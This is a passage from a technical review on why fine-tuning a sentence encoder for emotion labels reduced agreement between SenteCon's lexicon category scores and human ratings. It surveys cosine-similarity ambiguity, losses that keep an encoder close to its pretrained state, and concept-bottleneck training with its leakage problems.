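The proof covers only categories of two words, and the extension to larger ones is a conjecture. Abrahao measured a closely related quantity, the spread in the direction that separates the two words, for 286 pairs in four language models. The spread always exceeded its minimum, typically by a factor of about 21, so the bound is correct but loose.

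There is a minimum spread because the loss rewards the model for telling the two words apart. A loss on emotion labels gives no reward for telling angry lines about family from angry lines about money, so both I and the minimum spread are zero for that distinction. Any information about content that remains after fine-tuning is therefore left over from pretraining. An auxiliary loss that required the encoder to predict words would make some of this spread necessary again.

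### What a loss leaves open about cosines

Even without collapse, a task loss may not determine the cosines between embeddings. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows this for linear recommender models, which predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their two embeddings. Multiplying the first number in every item's embedding by 3 and dividing the first number in every user's embedding by 3 leaves all the predictions the same but changes the cosines between items.

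For example, a user at (2, 1) and two items at (1, 1) and (1, −1) give predictions of 3 and 1, and the cosine between the items is 0. After the rescaling, the user is at (0.67, 1) and the items are at (3, 1) and (3, −1). The predictions are still 3 and 1, but the cosine is now 0.8.

With one common form of regularization (a penalty that keeps a model simple), all these versions score equally well on the training objective, so the cosines are arbitrary. Steck and colleagues derive an extreme case in which the cosine between any two different items is zero. Another form of regularization, which penalizes the two sets of embeddings separately, gives unique cosines, but these don't necessarily match similarity of meaning. Steck and colleagues expect similar or worse problems in deep networks, but do not prove it.

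A linear task head has the same freedom. Multiplying the same coordinate of every embedding by 3 and dividing the matching column of W by 3 leaves each text's predicted probabilities unchanged. The emotion loss therefore does not directly constrain the cosine between a sentence and a centroid. The cosines will still not be random, because fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and moves them in particular directions.

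*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that the training is at fault, not the cosine. If training scales every embedding to length 1 before computing the loss, the rescaling is no longer possible because it would change the lengths. Scaling the embeddings to length 1 after training does not help, because training has already produced one of the many versions.

The proof fails in a special case. The embeddings (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) have length 1 and a cosine of 0. Rescaling the two axes turns them into (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5), which still have length 1 but a cosine of 0.5. Both lengths stay at 1 only because the two original embeddings have the same squared coordinates. A large and varied set of texts would rule out this case, so Bouhsine's practical advice still holds.

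The debate matters here because Lin and Morency's encoder probably came from Sentence Transformers, whose models Bouhsine gives as an example of training that makes cosines meaningful. Further training with an ordinary classifier head no longer requires cosines to be meaningful.

### Five explanations and how to tell them apart

These mechanisms, together with a possible mismatch in pooling, give five candidate explanations for the drop in agreement.

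| Explanation | What changed | Distinguishing prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Label-direction shift | Sentences and centroids gained large components along the directions that separate the labels | Removing those few directions restores most of the agreement |
| Erased content | Texts with the same label lost their differences in topic | Even a predictor trained on people's ratings does worse with the fine-tuned embeddings |
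| Moved centroids | The centroids no longer represent their categories | New centroids, built from sentences that people rated high on each category, restore agreement, but removing label directions does not |
| Loss of earlier similarity training | Cosines became a worse measure of meaning in general | Agreement with similarity ratings of sentence pairs also falls, and an MPNet without the earlier training shows little or no drop |
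| Pooling mismatch | Training and scoring used different summaries of the token vectors | The drop shrinks if the task head reads the same average that SenteCon uses |

The label-direction shift best explains why the category scores gained so much accuracy on MELD's emotion labels while the full embedding gained so little. It is also easy to test by removing the directions given by the differences between the class averages of the fine-tuned embeddings, at most six for emotion. The test should report emotional categories separately, because the directions that separate joy from anger carry part of those categories' meaning. Only six of the 52 categories are directly about emotion (affect, positive emotion, negative emotion, anxiety, anger and sadness), so removing the directions could hurt those six and still raise the overall correlation.

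Erased content should do most harm to categories that the labels ignore, such as money or religion, and least to anger and sadness.

For moved centroids, the best evidence is that SenteCon and SenteCon+ fell alike, which counts against single-word centroids as the only cause.

Centroids in general could still be the problem. SenteCon+ chooses its sentences by keyword, so if most lines that mention work are unhappy, its work centroid will reflect unhappiness as well as work. Lin and Morency also tried several centroids per category with the fine-tuned encoder. Accuracy on emotion labels fell slightly, from 57.2% with one centroid to 55.5% with four, but they did not compare these versions with the human ratings.

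The loss of earlier similarity training could explain the lower agreement with human ratings only if Lin and Morency used all-mpnet-base-v2, which had such training. An encoder without it may have little agreement to lose. For example, on Tomihari and Sato's entailment data, the pretrained RoBERTa gave different texts an average cosine similarity of 0.996.

A pooling mismatch is possible because SenteCon averages the vectors of all tokens, while standard classifier heads often use only one. A question on Hugging Face's forum, *What is the purpose of the additional dense layer in classification heads?*, quotes the code of the RoBERTa head in the software library that Lin and Morency used. This head passes the vector of the start-of-text marker through an extra layer before predicting the label. Lin and Morency do not say how their own head worked. If it was of this kind, the loss was computed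 from the marker's final vector, and the other tokens' final vectors changed only because they share the encoder's weights.

The start marker would then carry more information about the label than the other tokens, and it would count for more in short texts. A single lexicon word typically has three tokens, including its start and end markers, so the start marker makes up a third of the average, compared with a twentieth in a line of 20 tokens. The extra layer also weakens the six-dimension limit. The direct pull on any one text still lies in at most six dimensions, but these can differ between texts because the layer is nonlinear. Removing six directions shared by all texts might then restore only part of the agreement, even if the label is the only cause of the drop.

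## Experiments with losses that hold an encoder close to its pretrained state

Most of the explanations for the drop in agreement start from the same event, which is that fine-tuning moves embeddings away from where earlier training had put them. The most direct remedy is a preservation loss, a second loss term that penalises this movement:

total loss = task loss + λ × distance from the pretrained model

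Here λ scales the second term. The distance can be between the two models' weights, internal features, outputs, or similarity scores for pairs of texts. Researchers developed these losses mainly to stop networks from forgetting earlier tasks, and many of the experiments use images. Only two of the experiments below measured agreement with human ratings of text, and both used similarity ratings, not ratings of named categories.

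### Holding the weights

Networks usually train with weight decay, a small penalty that pulls every weight towards zero to keep the model simple. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, argue that zero is the wrong target for a pretrained network. Their penalty, L2-SP, pulls the weights towards their starting point instead:

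penalty = (α/2) × |w − w⁰|² + (β/2) × |v|²

Here w denotes the inherited weights and w⁰ their pretrained values. The new task head has no pretrained values, so its weights v still decay towards zero.

The penalty mostly restrains weights that matter little to the new task. If h measures how sharply the task loss rises when a weight leaves its best value, the weight ends up at approximately

(h × best value for the task + α × pretrained value) / (h + α)

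With a pretrained value of 1, a best value of 3 and α = 1, a weight with h = 9 moves to 2.8, while one with h = 0.25 moves only to 1.4. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the formula relies on strong simplifications, but it shows why the penalty need not stop the network from learning.

They tested it on image classifiers trained to recognise objects or scenes. After fine-tuning the classifiers on a new set of images, they restored the original classification layer without retraining it and measured how far accuracy on the original task had fallen.

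| New task | Accuracy, weight decay | Accuracy, L2-SP | Fall on old task, weight decay | Fall on old task, L2-SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor scenes | 79.6% | 84.2% | 24.1 points | 5.3 points |
| Dog breeds | 81.4% | 85.1% | 14.1 points | 4.7 points |
| Objects, 30 images per class | 81.5% | 83.5% | 15.4 points | 4.2 points |
| Objects, 60 images per class | 85.3% | 86.4% | 16.9 points | 3.6 points |

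This way of measuring forgetting suits the SenteCon question better than a probe does, because the old classification layer cannot adapt to the changed features, just as a cosine cannot adapt to changed embeddings. But the comparison may overstate the benefit of L2-SP, because ordinary weight decay pulls the weights away from their pretrained values and could cause some of the forgetting.

Elastic weight consolidation is a refinement that puts a larger penalty on changes to weights that were important for the original task. It reduced the falls only slightly further, for example from 5.3 to 4.9 points after training on indoor scenes.

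### Holding the features

Two networks with very different weights can compute almost the same thing, so distance between weights is only a rough guide to a change in behaviour. Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, penalise changes in the features themselves. Their loss, LDIFS, is

total loss = task loss + λ × (1/N) × Σ |Φ(x) − Φ₀(x)|², summed over the N training examples x

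Φ(x) is a vector that concatenates the network's internal features for x from several layers, and Φ₀(x) is the corresponding vector from the pretrained network.

Mukhoti and colleagues experimented on image encoders, mainly CLIP's. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together on 400 million captioned images to give an image and its caption similar embeddings. They fine-tuned the image encoder on ten datasets in turn, including satellite photographs, traffic signs and house numbers. To measure what it had forgotten, they trained a linear probe on each of the other datasets before and after fine-tuning and compared the accuracies. These are the averages over the ten fine-tuning datasets.

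| Training | Accuracy on the new task | Change in probe accuracy elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 91.9% | −4.4 |
| Ordinary, head trained first | 91.6% | −2.6 |
| L2-SP | 90.8% | −1.6 |
| L2-SP, head trained first | 90.7% | +0.3 |
| LDIFS | 92.0% | +0.5 |
| LDIFS, head trained first | 91.7% | +0.9 |

LDIFS prevented more forgetting than L2-SP and did not lower accuracy on the new task, whereas L2-SP lowered it by about a point. Ordinary fine-tuning did the most harm when the new task was reading house numbers. In that case, probe accuracy on the other datasets fell by 11.1 points with ordinary fine-tuning, 2.8 with L2-SP and 0.7 with LDIFS. The results were similar for several other image encoders, including two kinds trained without text.

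A probe is a lenient test for SenteCon's purposes. CLIP can also classify an image without further training by comparing the image's embedding with the text embedding of each class name, which is much like comparing a sentence with a category centroid. Mukhoti and colleagues chose not to measure forgetting this way because a fine-tuned image encoder can become misaligned with the text encoder while its embeddings still contain the information needed to classify the image. That choice is sensible for measuring what information the encoder retains, but this kind of misalignment can also distort category scores, and a probe may not detect it.

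The penalty itself should still help, since it limits how far the embeddings can move. If a sentence's embedding e and a centroid c both have length 1, and e₀ and c₀ are their pretrained versions, then

e · c − e₀ · c₀ = (e − e₀) · c + e₀ · (c − c₀)

The terms on the right are at most the distances that the sentence and the centroid have moved. If the sentence moves by 0.05 and the centroid by 0.03, the category score changes by at most 0.08. A change that large could still reorder some of SenteCon's categories.

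Mukhoti and colleagues found that forgetting was clearly worse when they penalised changes in the last layer only than when they included earlier layers. Although they applied the penalty only to the training images, the features of images from other datasets also stayed close to the originals, perhaps because holding several layers in place makes the network process all inputs more as it did before. If text encoders behave in the same way, a penalty on MELD's lines would also partly protect the embeddings of the lexicon words from which SenteCon builds its centroids.

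### Holding the outputs

A looser approach lets the weights and features change as long as the network's outputs stay close to the original ones. *Learning without Forgetting* (2016) first runs the original network on the new task's training examples and records its outputs for the old tasks. During fine-tuning, a second loss term keeps the network's old-task outputs close to these recordings, so the method needs no data from the old tasks.

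The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p_k × ln(p_k / q_k)

The original network gives answer k the probability p_k, and the fine-tuned one gives it q_k. If the probabilities of two answers change from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.15. *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (2026) first divides both networks' raw outputs by a temperature of 2. This makes the probabilities less extreme (0.9 and 0.1 become 0.75 and 0.25), so unlikely answers count for more.

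This method did poorly in a comparison by Mukhoti and colleagues, who trained CLIP on house numbers, then small photographs, then aerial scenes. Average probe accuracy on six other datasets fell by 4.2 points, about as much as with ordinary fine-tuning after training the head. With LDIFS, it rose by 0.1 points.

Because MPNet has no old classification task whose answers a loss could preserve, an alternative is to continue its pretraining task of predicting hidden words during fine-tuning. The theory of neural collapse suggests that this would help keep texts with the same label apart in the encoder's representations. *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models* (He, Chen and Zhu, 2023) added a word-prediction loss to fine-tuning on three language tasks. Accuracy was competitive with other methods, and the model's confidence matched its rate of correct answers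 better than with any of them, on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of text. This is encouraging, but that match concerns only the task predictions and could improve without affecting category scores.

The strongest recent results for holding outputs close to a reference model's come from generative language models. Kaplan and colleagues, in the same study that taught a model invented facts about places, also taught models real facts that were new to them. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on other facts, which the model had known well, by about 15 percentage points from its peak. With self-distillation, the drop was about 2 points. This method adds a KL term that keeps the model's outputs close to those of a frozen copy of itself, taken after one pass through questions it could already answer. The model still learned nearly as many of the new facts as with ordinary fine-tuning (within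 1.5 points).

The effect also appeared in more realistic training on 15,000 instruction-following examples. Accuracy on known facts fell from its peak by 7.4 points with ordinary fine-tuning and by 1.7 points with self-distillation. Self-distillation also did slightly better on a test of instruction-following.

Penalties on the weights did not achieve this. Kaplan and colleagues tried L2 penalties towards an earlier copy of the model, elastic weight consolidation and stronger weight decay. Final accuracy on the known facts was between 78% and 84% with these methods, compared with 91% for self-distillation. A stronger L2 penalty reduced forgetting only when it also stopped the model from learning new facts. The researchers argue that the harm comes from changes in a few directions that affect the model's answers, while a weight penalty treats changes in every direction alike. L2-SP may have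 worked on images because learning to tell dog breeds apart requires smaller changes than learning thousands of separate facts.

Self-distillation also refers to a method in which the teacher is the same model with a worked example in its prompt. The model generates its own answers and learns from the probabilities that the teacher gives them. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) reports higher accuracy on new tasks and much less forgetting than with ordinary fine-tuning. Learning from the model's own answers seems to help limit forgetting, because in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) a model trained on the teacher's finished answers instead forgot more. But *iSDFT* (2026) cites a case in which forgetting increased even when the model learned from its own answers. An encoder such as MPNet does not generate answers, so these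 results apply to it only by analogy.

### Holding pairwise similarities: S3BERT

S3BERT is the closest precedent for what Lin and Morency proposed, because its designers measured agreement with people both with and without the preservation loss. In *SBERT studies Meaning Representations*, Opitz and Frank (2022) wanted to explain why an encoder scores two sentences as similar. They started from all-MiniLM-L12-v2, a small encoder from the Sentence Transformers library. Like all-mpnet-base-v2, it had already been trained to give sentences with similar meanings similar embeddings. They trained only its last two layers.

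To get interpretable targets, Opitz and Frank used a program that turns a sentence into a graph of its meaning. The graph shows who did what to whom and marks features such as negation and quantity. They then used other programs to compare the graphs of two sentences and score their similarity in 15 aspects, for 1.5 million pairs of similar sentences and as many mismatched pairs. They assigned 16 of the embedding's 384 numbers to each aspect, leaving 144 with no assigned meaning.

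The first loss trains each part of the embedding to reproduce the score for its aspect:

aspect loss = (1/15) × Σ [M_k − β_k × cos(F_k, F′_k)]²

M_k is the graph-based score for aspect k, F_k and F′_k are the parts of the two embeddings for that aspect, and β_k is a scale factor that the model learns. The second term is the preservation loss, which they call the consistency loss:

consistency loss = [cos₀(s, s′) − cos(s, s′)]²

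Here cos₀ is the similarity of the two whole sentences as computed by the frozen original, and cos is their similarity as computed by the encoder in training. If these are 0.70 and 0.50, the loss is 0.04. Opitz and Frank gave the two losses equal weight. They applied the consistency loss to every combination of sentences across the pairs in a training batch, so a batch of 64 pairs supplies 4,096 similarities to preserve.

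They then compared the encoder's similarities with human ratings on three datasets, two of ordinary sentences and one of arguments about 28 controversial topics, such as fracking. The table shows Spearman's ρ.

| Encoder | Similarity (STSb) | Relatedness (SICK) | Arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.831 | 0.789 | 0.542 |
| Aspect loss only | 0.517 | 0.581 | 0.282 |
| Consistency loss only | 0.830 | 0.789 | – |
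| Both losses (S3BERT) | 0.837 | 0.791 | 0.564 |

Training with the aspect loss alone sharply reduced agreement with human judgements. On STSb, agreement fell to not far above 0.432, the score of a simple comparison of the words in the two sentences. Adding the consistency loss restored all of the lost agreement and produced small gains over the original encoder, which were statistically significant for STSb and for arguments across five training runs. These gains must come from the aspect loss, since training with the consistency loss alone left agreement unchanged.

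The encoder also learned its new task. Similarities from the part for quantity, for instance, correlated with the graph-based scores at 0.75, compared with 0.12 for the original encoder's whole embedding. For negation, the correlation rose from −0.02 to 0.33. The parts would have matched the graph-based scores only somewhat better without the consistency loss.

Most of the old information seems to have gone into the 144 unassigned numbers. Similarities computed from these alone correlated at 0.993 with S3BERT's overall similarities and at 0.833 with the human ratings on STSb.

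### Would a consistency loss protect category scores?

SenteCon compares sentences with centroids, not with each other, but its scores depend on the same kind of pairwise similarity. If all embeddings have length 1, the score of sentence s on a category is

score = mean of cos(s, w) / √(mean of cos(w, w′))

The first mean is over the category's words w, and the second is over all pairs of those words, including each word with itself. Suppose a category has two words, whose cosines with the sentence are 0.6 and 0.4 and whose cosine with each other is 0.7. The means are then 0.5 and 0.85, and the score is 0.5 / √0.85 = 0.54. Because the score depends only on these cosines, a consistency loss of zero on every sentence–word and word–word pair would leave all 52 scores unchanged.

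However, ordinary classification conflicts with this loss much more than S3BERT's task does. An encoder can rotate its embeddings without changing any of the cosines between them. For example, rotating (1, 0) and (0, 1) by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Their cosine is still 0, but each number now contains different information. S3BERT's task is largely to put particular information into particular numbers, so a rotation can achieve part of it without reducing consistency.

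Rotating the embeddings does not help a classifier, because a linear head can use any direction equally well. If all embeddings had length 1 and the consistency loss stayed at exactly zero for all texts, the head could do no better than on the frozen encoder. To improve accuracy, training has to change some of the cosines, for example by moving the embeddings of angry lines closer together. The weight λ controls how much the cosines can change.

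S3BERT's task was also favourable in three other ways. Its targets measure similarity of meaning and agree moderately well with people (the main graph-based scores correlate with the STSb ratings at about 0.6), whereas emotion labels give no information about most of SenteCon's categories. The aspect loss did not apply to 144 of the numbers in S3BERT's embedding, whereas a classifier head normally takes the whole embedding as input. The consistency loss protected the similarity of two sentences, which is what the raters had judged.

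*Task-Conditional Flow Matching for Balanced Multilingual Text Embedding Adaptation* (Bhatt, Kumar S and Singh, August 2026) suggests that the approach extends beyond S3BERT's unusual task. It adapts a current text encoder, Harrier-0.6B, to Indian languages with a mixture of translation, classification and search data, using two preservation losses together. One penalises 1 − cos(f(x), f₀(x)), the change in direction of each text's embedding, and the other is essentially S3BERT's consistency loss for all pairs in a batch. The table shows the change in score relative to the frozen encoder, in points out of 100. Contrastive training moves matching texts together and others apart, and the full method adds a loss that aligns translations.

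| Training | Similarity ratings | Classification | Pair classification | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, no preservation | −3.83 | +2.91 | +4.45 | −6.08 |
| Contrastive, with preservation | +0.46 | +2.26 | +6.27 | +0.11 |
| Full method, no preservation | −8.99 | +3.25 | +6.41 | −12.48 |
| Full method, with preservation | +2.24 | +3.27 | +3.95 | +1.03 |

In both comparisons, agreement with similarity ratings fell without the preservation losses and rose with them. Without these losses, classification improved while agreement worsened, as in Lin and Morency's result. Bhatt and colleagues did not test the two preservation losses separately, so their relative importance is unknown. They also kept mixing earlier translation data into the later stages of training, which probably helped limit forgetting in every version.

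### Objections and replies

At best, a preservation loss normally keeps the agreement that the pretrained model already had. SenteCon's average correlation with the pretrained encoder was only 0.31 on the ten published lines, so preserving it fully would still leave SenteCon far below the reliability ceiling. S3BERT and the encoder of Bhatt and colleagues ended up slightly above their starting points, but the improvement had to come from the new training data. MELD's labels might improve the scores for anger or sadness in this way, but they are unlikely to improve those for money or religion. Avoiding the drop in agreement would still be useful, because it was large enough to put SenteCon below plain word counts.

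The loss also preserves the pretrained model's faults. Mukhoti and colleagues warn that it can carry biases into the fine-tuned model. In SenteCon's case, the faults include linking "this is a test" with the ocean. One remedy might be to use a different model as the reference. A penalty on weights needs a reference with the same architecture, but a penalty on pairwise similarities compares only cosines, so it could use any encoder that agrees better with people, even one with embeddings of a different size.

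The effects on task accuracy were mixed but mostly reassuring. L2-SP raised it on small image datasets and lowered it by about a point in the tests on CLIP, while LDIFS did not clearly lower it. In Bhatt and colleagues' full method, preservation left classification unchanged but reduced the gain on pair classification by about 2.5 points.

SenteCon has a more basic problem, because its classifier takes the category scores as input. Fine-tuning made the scores better predictors of emotion by changing them, so a loss that held every score fixed would prevent that gain. A researcher who wants unchanged scores could compute them with a frozen copy of the encoder and use the fine-tuned one for predictions. The scores would then agree with people as well as before, but they would no longer explain the predictions. A preservation loss is therefore useful only if some changes to the scores improve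 prediction without harming agreement. The S3BERT results make this plausible, but no one has shown it for category scores.

In *Learning without Forgetting*, a larger weight λ favours the old task over the new one. Mukhoti and colleagues chose their λ by accuracy on held-out examples of the new task, and they note that this may not give the least forgetting. Accuracy on emotion labels would be an equally poor guide to agreement with people, so anyone using such a loss with SenteCon would need to set aside some human ratings to choose λ.

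The experimenter must also choose which texts the penalty covers, and more text does not necessarily help. *Diagnosing the Performance Trade-off in Moral Alignment* (2025) fine-tuned BERT to reduce gender stereotypes and found that adding training data increased overall forgetting, which a regularization term did not reduce. For SenteCon, the formula for the category score at least shows which pairs matter: sentences with lexicon words, and lexicon words with each other.

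A smaller concern is having to run a second, frozen encoder during training. *Infusing fine-grained visual knowledge to Vision-Language Models* (2025), which combines a penalty on weights with a penalty similar to LDIFS, avoids this by computing the original embeddings once and storing them.

### Low-rank adapters, weight averaging and gentler training

Some methods limit the change to an encoder without any extra loss term. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) freeze the pretrained weights and add to each chosen weight matrix the product of two much thinner ones. For a matrix of 768 by 768, an adapter of rank 8 has 12,288 trainable numbers instead of 589,824. Weight averaging takes place after ordinary fine-tuning and mixes the two sets of weights:

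final weights = (1 − a) × pretrained weights + a × fine-tuned weights

Mukhoti and colleagues found that this reduced forgetting further when they combined it with the fine-tuning methods they had tested. It also lets a researcher try many values of a without retraining, whereas each new rank or λ requires another training run. Neither method acts directly on the similarities that people judge. Adapters are also not always enough. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiments with new facts, LoRA did not come close to self-distillation at any rank they tried.

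A recent experiment on a text encoder suggests that the amount of training can matter more than the preservation loss. In *When Synthetic Data Hurts*, Murtaza, Nie and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, mostly on synthetic data, to find the right instructions for an AI agent's task in a collection of 34,396 items. They tried four penalties, which applied to changes in the weights, changes in the weights scaled by importance, changes in the embeddings, and changes in the outputs. All four preserved performance on real tasks, and the paper recommends such penalties, but its additional tests suggest a different cause. The table shows the share of a task's correct items that appeared in the top ten results. Each figure is an average over three training runs, except for the frozen encoder, which was not fine-tuned. The penalty in the table is the one on embeddings.

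| Training | Adapter rank | λ | Synthetic tasks (2,414) | Real tasks, set 1 (21) | Real tasks, set 2 (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (frozen) | – | – | 0.534 | 0.549 | 0.850 |
| Gentle | 8 | 0 | 0.609 | 0.539 | 0.850 |
| Gentle | 8 | 0.1 | 0.610 | 0.539 | 0.850 |
| Gentle | 32 | 0 | 0.614 | 0.515 | 0.817 |
| Gentle | 32 | 0.1 | 0.615 | 0.501 | 0.783 |
| Aggressive | 16 | 0 | 0.586 | 0.505 | 0.583 |
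| Aggressive | 32 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.492 | 0.683 |

At rank 8, the results without the penalty (λ = 0) are practically the same as with it. The gentle runs differed from the aggressive ones in having a learning rate a quarter as large and adapters in fewer parts of the network. The sets of real tasks are tiny, but six much larger search datasets showed the same contrast. The average on those datasets was 0.591 for the frozen encoder, 0.592 after gentle training with the penalty and 0.550 after aggressive training at rank 16.

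Murtaza and colleagues did not combine aggressive training with a penalty, so their results do not show that penalties are useless. A penalty on movement has little effect when training barely moves the encoder, but the results of S3BERT and of Bhatt and colleagues show that it can have a large effect when training moves the encoder further. Lin and Morency trained their encoder for up to 15 passes through the data, so a lower learning rate or fewer passes might have avoided part of the drop in agreement without a second loss term.

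## Experiments with losses that train on concept labels

A preservation loss can normally only keep the agreement the pretrained encoder already had. A concept-label loss could improve on that, because it trains each named score to match labels for what the text expresses. If people supply the labels, this is the most literal version of the loss Lin and Morency proposed. But most of the experiments used images, and none used SenteCon's categories.

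### Concept bottleneck models

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) divides a network into two parts. The first predicts named concepts from the input, and the second predicts the task label from those concepts alone. A radiologist can see that the network gave a knee X-ray a high arthritis grade because it detected a bone spur. If the spur is only a flaw in the image, the radiologist can correct the concept and get a new grade. SenteCon followed by a linear layer has the same design, with 52 category scores as the concepts, but Lin and Morency did not train those scores on labels.

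The loss for training both parts together is

total loss = task loss + λ × Σ (concept loss for c), summed over the concepts c

Each concept loss measures how far the network's score for a concept is from the concept's label. When λ = 0, training is ordinary fine-tuning, and no loss term trains a score to match the concept it is named after.

Koh and colleagues compared this joint training with two alternatives. Independent training fits the two parts separately, with the task part trained on the true concept labels. Sequential training fits the concept part first, then trains the task part on its predictions. Only joint training lets the task loss change the concept scores.

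The experiments used 36,369 knee X-rays labelled with 10 clinical concepts, and 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species labelled with 112 attributes such as wing colour. The table shows errors, so lower is better. The knee errors are root mean square errors on grades from 0 to 3.

| Training | Knee grade | Knee concepts | Bird species | Bird attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
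| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Task loss only | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |
| Concept loss without a bottleneck | 0.425 | – | 16.2% | – |

The concept errors for the network trained with only a task loss come from linear probes. Even though these probes were trained to predict the concepts, their predictions were clearly less accurate than those of the networks trained with a concept loss.

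The network in the last row has an auxiliary concept loss, but its classifier can use the whole last layer instead of only the concepts. On both datasets, it made fewer task errors than the network trained with only a task loss, so learning named concepts does not have to lower accuracy. Koh and colleagues did not pursue this version because a user cannot change its predictions by correcting a concept. They do not report how accurate its concepts were.

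The bird results are less relevant to SenteCon than they look because the birds' concept labels follow from the task label. To remove noise, the researchers gave every bird of a species the same attributes by majority vote, so all crows are labelled as having black wings, whatever the photograph shows. In MELD, the equivalent would be giving every angry line the same family rating. The knee labels can differ between patients with the same grade, as human ratings of angry lines would, but radiologists also use these concepts to assign the grade. Concepts such as family and money are much less informative about a speaker's emotion than the knee concepts are about the grade.

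Koh and colleagues also analysed when a bottleneck should help. In a linear model whose target depends only on the concepts, they compared an independently trained bottleneck with an ordinary model. With very many training examples, the ratio of their avoidable errors is at most

(k/d × σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

Here k is the number of concepts, d is the number of inputs, and σ_Y² and σ_C² are the noise in the task and concept labels. For 52 concepts and 768 inputs, the limit is 0.53 if both sets of labels are equally noisy, and 0.81 if the concept labels have four times as much noise. Noisy human ratings would therefore remove much of the advantage, even in this favourable case.

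### When a score carries more than its name

To test whether the networks used the concepts as intended, Koh and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with their true values. Correcting just two concepts cut the error in the knee grade from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. But in a jointly trained network with λ = 0.01, correcting the concepts slightly raised the error, because the task part had learned to use something in the scores other than the concepts.

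Leakage occurs when a concept score carries information about the task label beyond what the concept means. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) calls it the most fundamental drawback of learning concepts from labels. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) trained networks with a single concept. Networks trained independently or sequentially predicted the target about as well as the concept's true value did, but joint training put extra information about the target into the score.

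Training the concepts separately does not always prevent leakage. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to recognise whether a handwritten digit was a four or a five, using images that included neither. They then froze it and trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only the first network's scores for "four" and "five". The true concept labels are "no" for every image, so they give no help and accuracy should be 50%, but it was 69%.

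The scores were informative because they were probabilities, not yes-or-no answers. An image that looks slightly like a four gets a slightly higher score for four than one that looks nothing like a four, and these small differences preserve some information about the digit's shape. SenteCon's cosines can preserve even more information in this way. "This is a test" has a score of 0.28 for ocean, and a classifier can use small differences in that score even when no sentence in the data mentions the sea.

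Another of their experiments resembles the SenteCon study more closely. They generated data with three independent yes-or-no concepts and a task label that was positive if at least two of them were true, but gave the network labels for only two of the concepts. When exactly one of those two is true, the task label depends on the missing concept, so even perfect knowledge of the two gives an AUC of only 0.875. After joint training, the network reached 0.999. The network's score for each labelled concept also predicted the missing concept, with an AUC of about 0.75.

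Label information probably also leaked into the category scores in SenteCon. After fine-tuning, these scores predicted emotion almost as well as the full embedding did, although 52 mostly topical categories should not contain that much information about emotion. Lin and Morency used no concept loss, which corresponds to λ = 0. The shift along label directions described earlier is one way the leaked information could enter the cosines.

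Concept scores can leak information and still agree with human judgements. Mahinpei and colleagues found that each named score was still the best predictor of its own concept. A small amount of leaked information can help a classifier without changing which texts score high for family. In SenteCon, the added information may have lowered agreement because it was large compared with the small differences between category scores. A concept-label loss could therefore restore agreement without removing all the leakage. The family score would then match readers' ratings, but its weight in the classifier could still reflect something other than family.

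### Measuring leakage

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as the information that the predicted concepts ĉ give about the task label y when the true concepts c are already known:

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H is entropy, which measures the remaining uncertainty. Estimating leakage for SenteCon would require two classifiers, one that predicts emotion from people's category ratings and one that predicts it from both the ratings and the category scores. The estimated leakage is how much lower the second classifier's average loss is. In tests on artificial data, the estimate generally fell when the researchers lowered the true leakage. But it was sometimes negative, which true leakage cannot be, so Lin and Morency's 100 rated lines are probably too few for a reliable estimate.

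Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage separately for each concept i:

CTL_i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i, y) − I(c_i, y)] / H(y))

I is the mutual information, or how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Suppose a dataset has two equally common emotions and people's family ratings are unrelated to them. If the family score is either high or low, and this identifies each emotion correctly 80% of the time, the score provides 0.28 bits of the 1 bit needed to identify the emotion, so the leakage for family is 0.28.

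A network can have this problem even when its ordinary accuracy is perfect. Parisini and colleagues trained two networks on images of simple shapes, one with λ = 0.1 and the other with λ = 0.01. Both had an accuracy of 1.000 on the concepts and the task. When the true concepts replaced the predicted ones, the network with λ = 0.1 lost no accuracy, but the other fell 67 percentage points short of a classifier trained on the true concepts. Across eight datasets, the correlation between CTL and this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

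They also varied the conditions of training to find out what causes leakage:

- **Too little weight on the concept loss.** Raising λ reduced leakage, but not to zero. Above about 10, the network learned the task poorly or leakage rose again.
- **Missing concepts.** Removing some of the concepts that the task needs increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.
- **A classifier that is too simple.** A linear layer on a nonlinear task increased leakage in 7 of 9 comparisons.
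- **Scores with more detail than the labels.** If the labels are only yes or no, a continuous score has room for other information.

Fine-tuned SenteCon has no concept loss, its categories leave out much of what determines emotion, and its linear layer may be too simple. Detailed scores are less of a problem for SenteCon because averaged human ratings are also graded.

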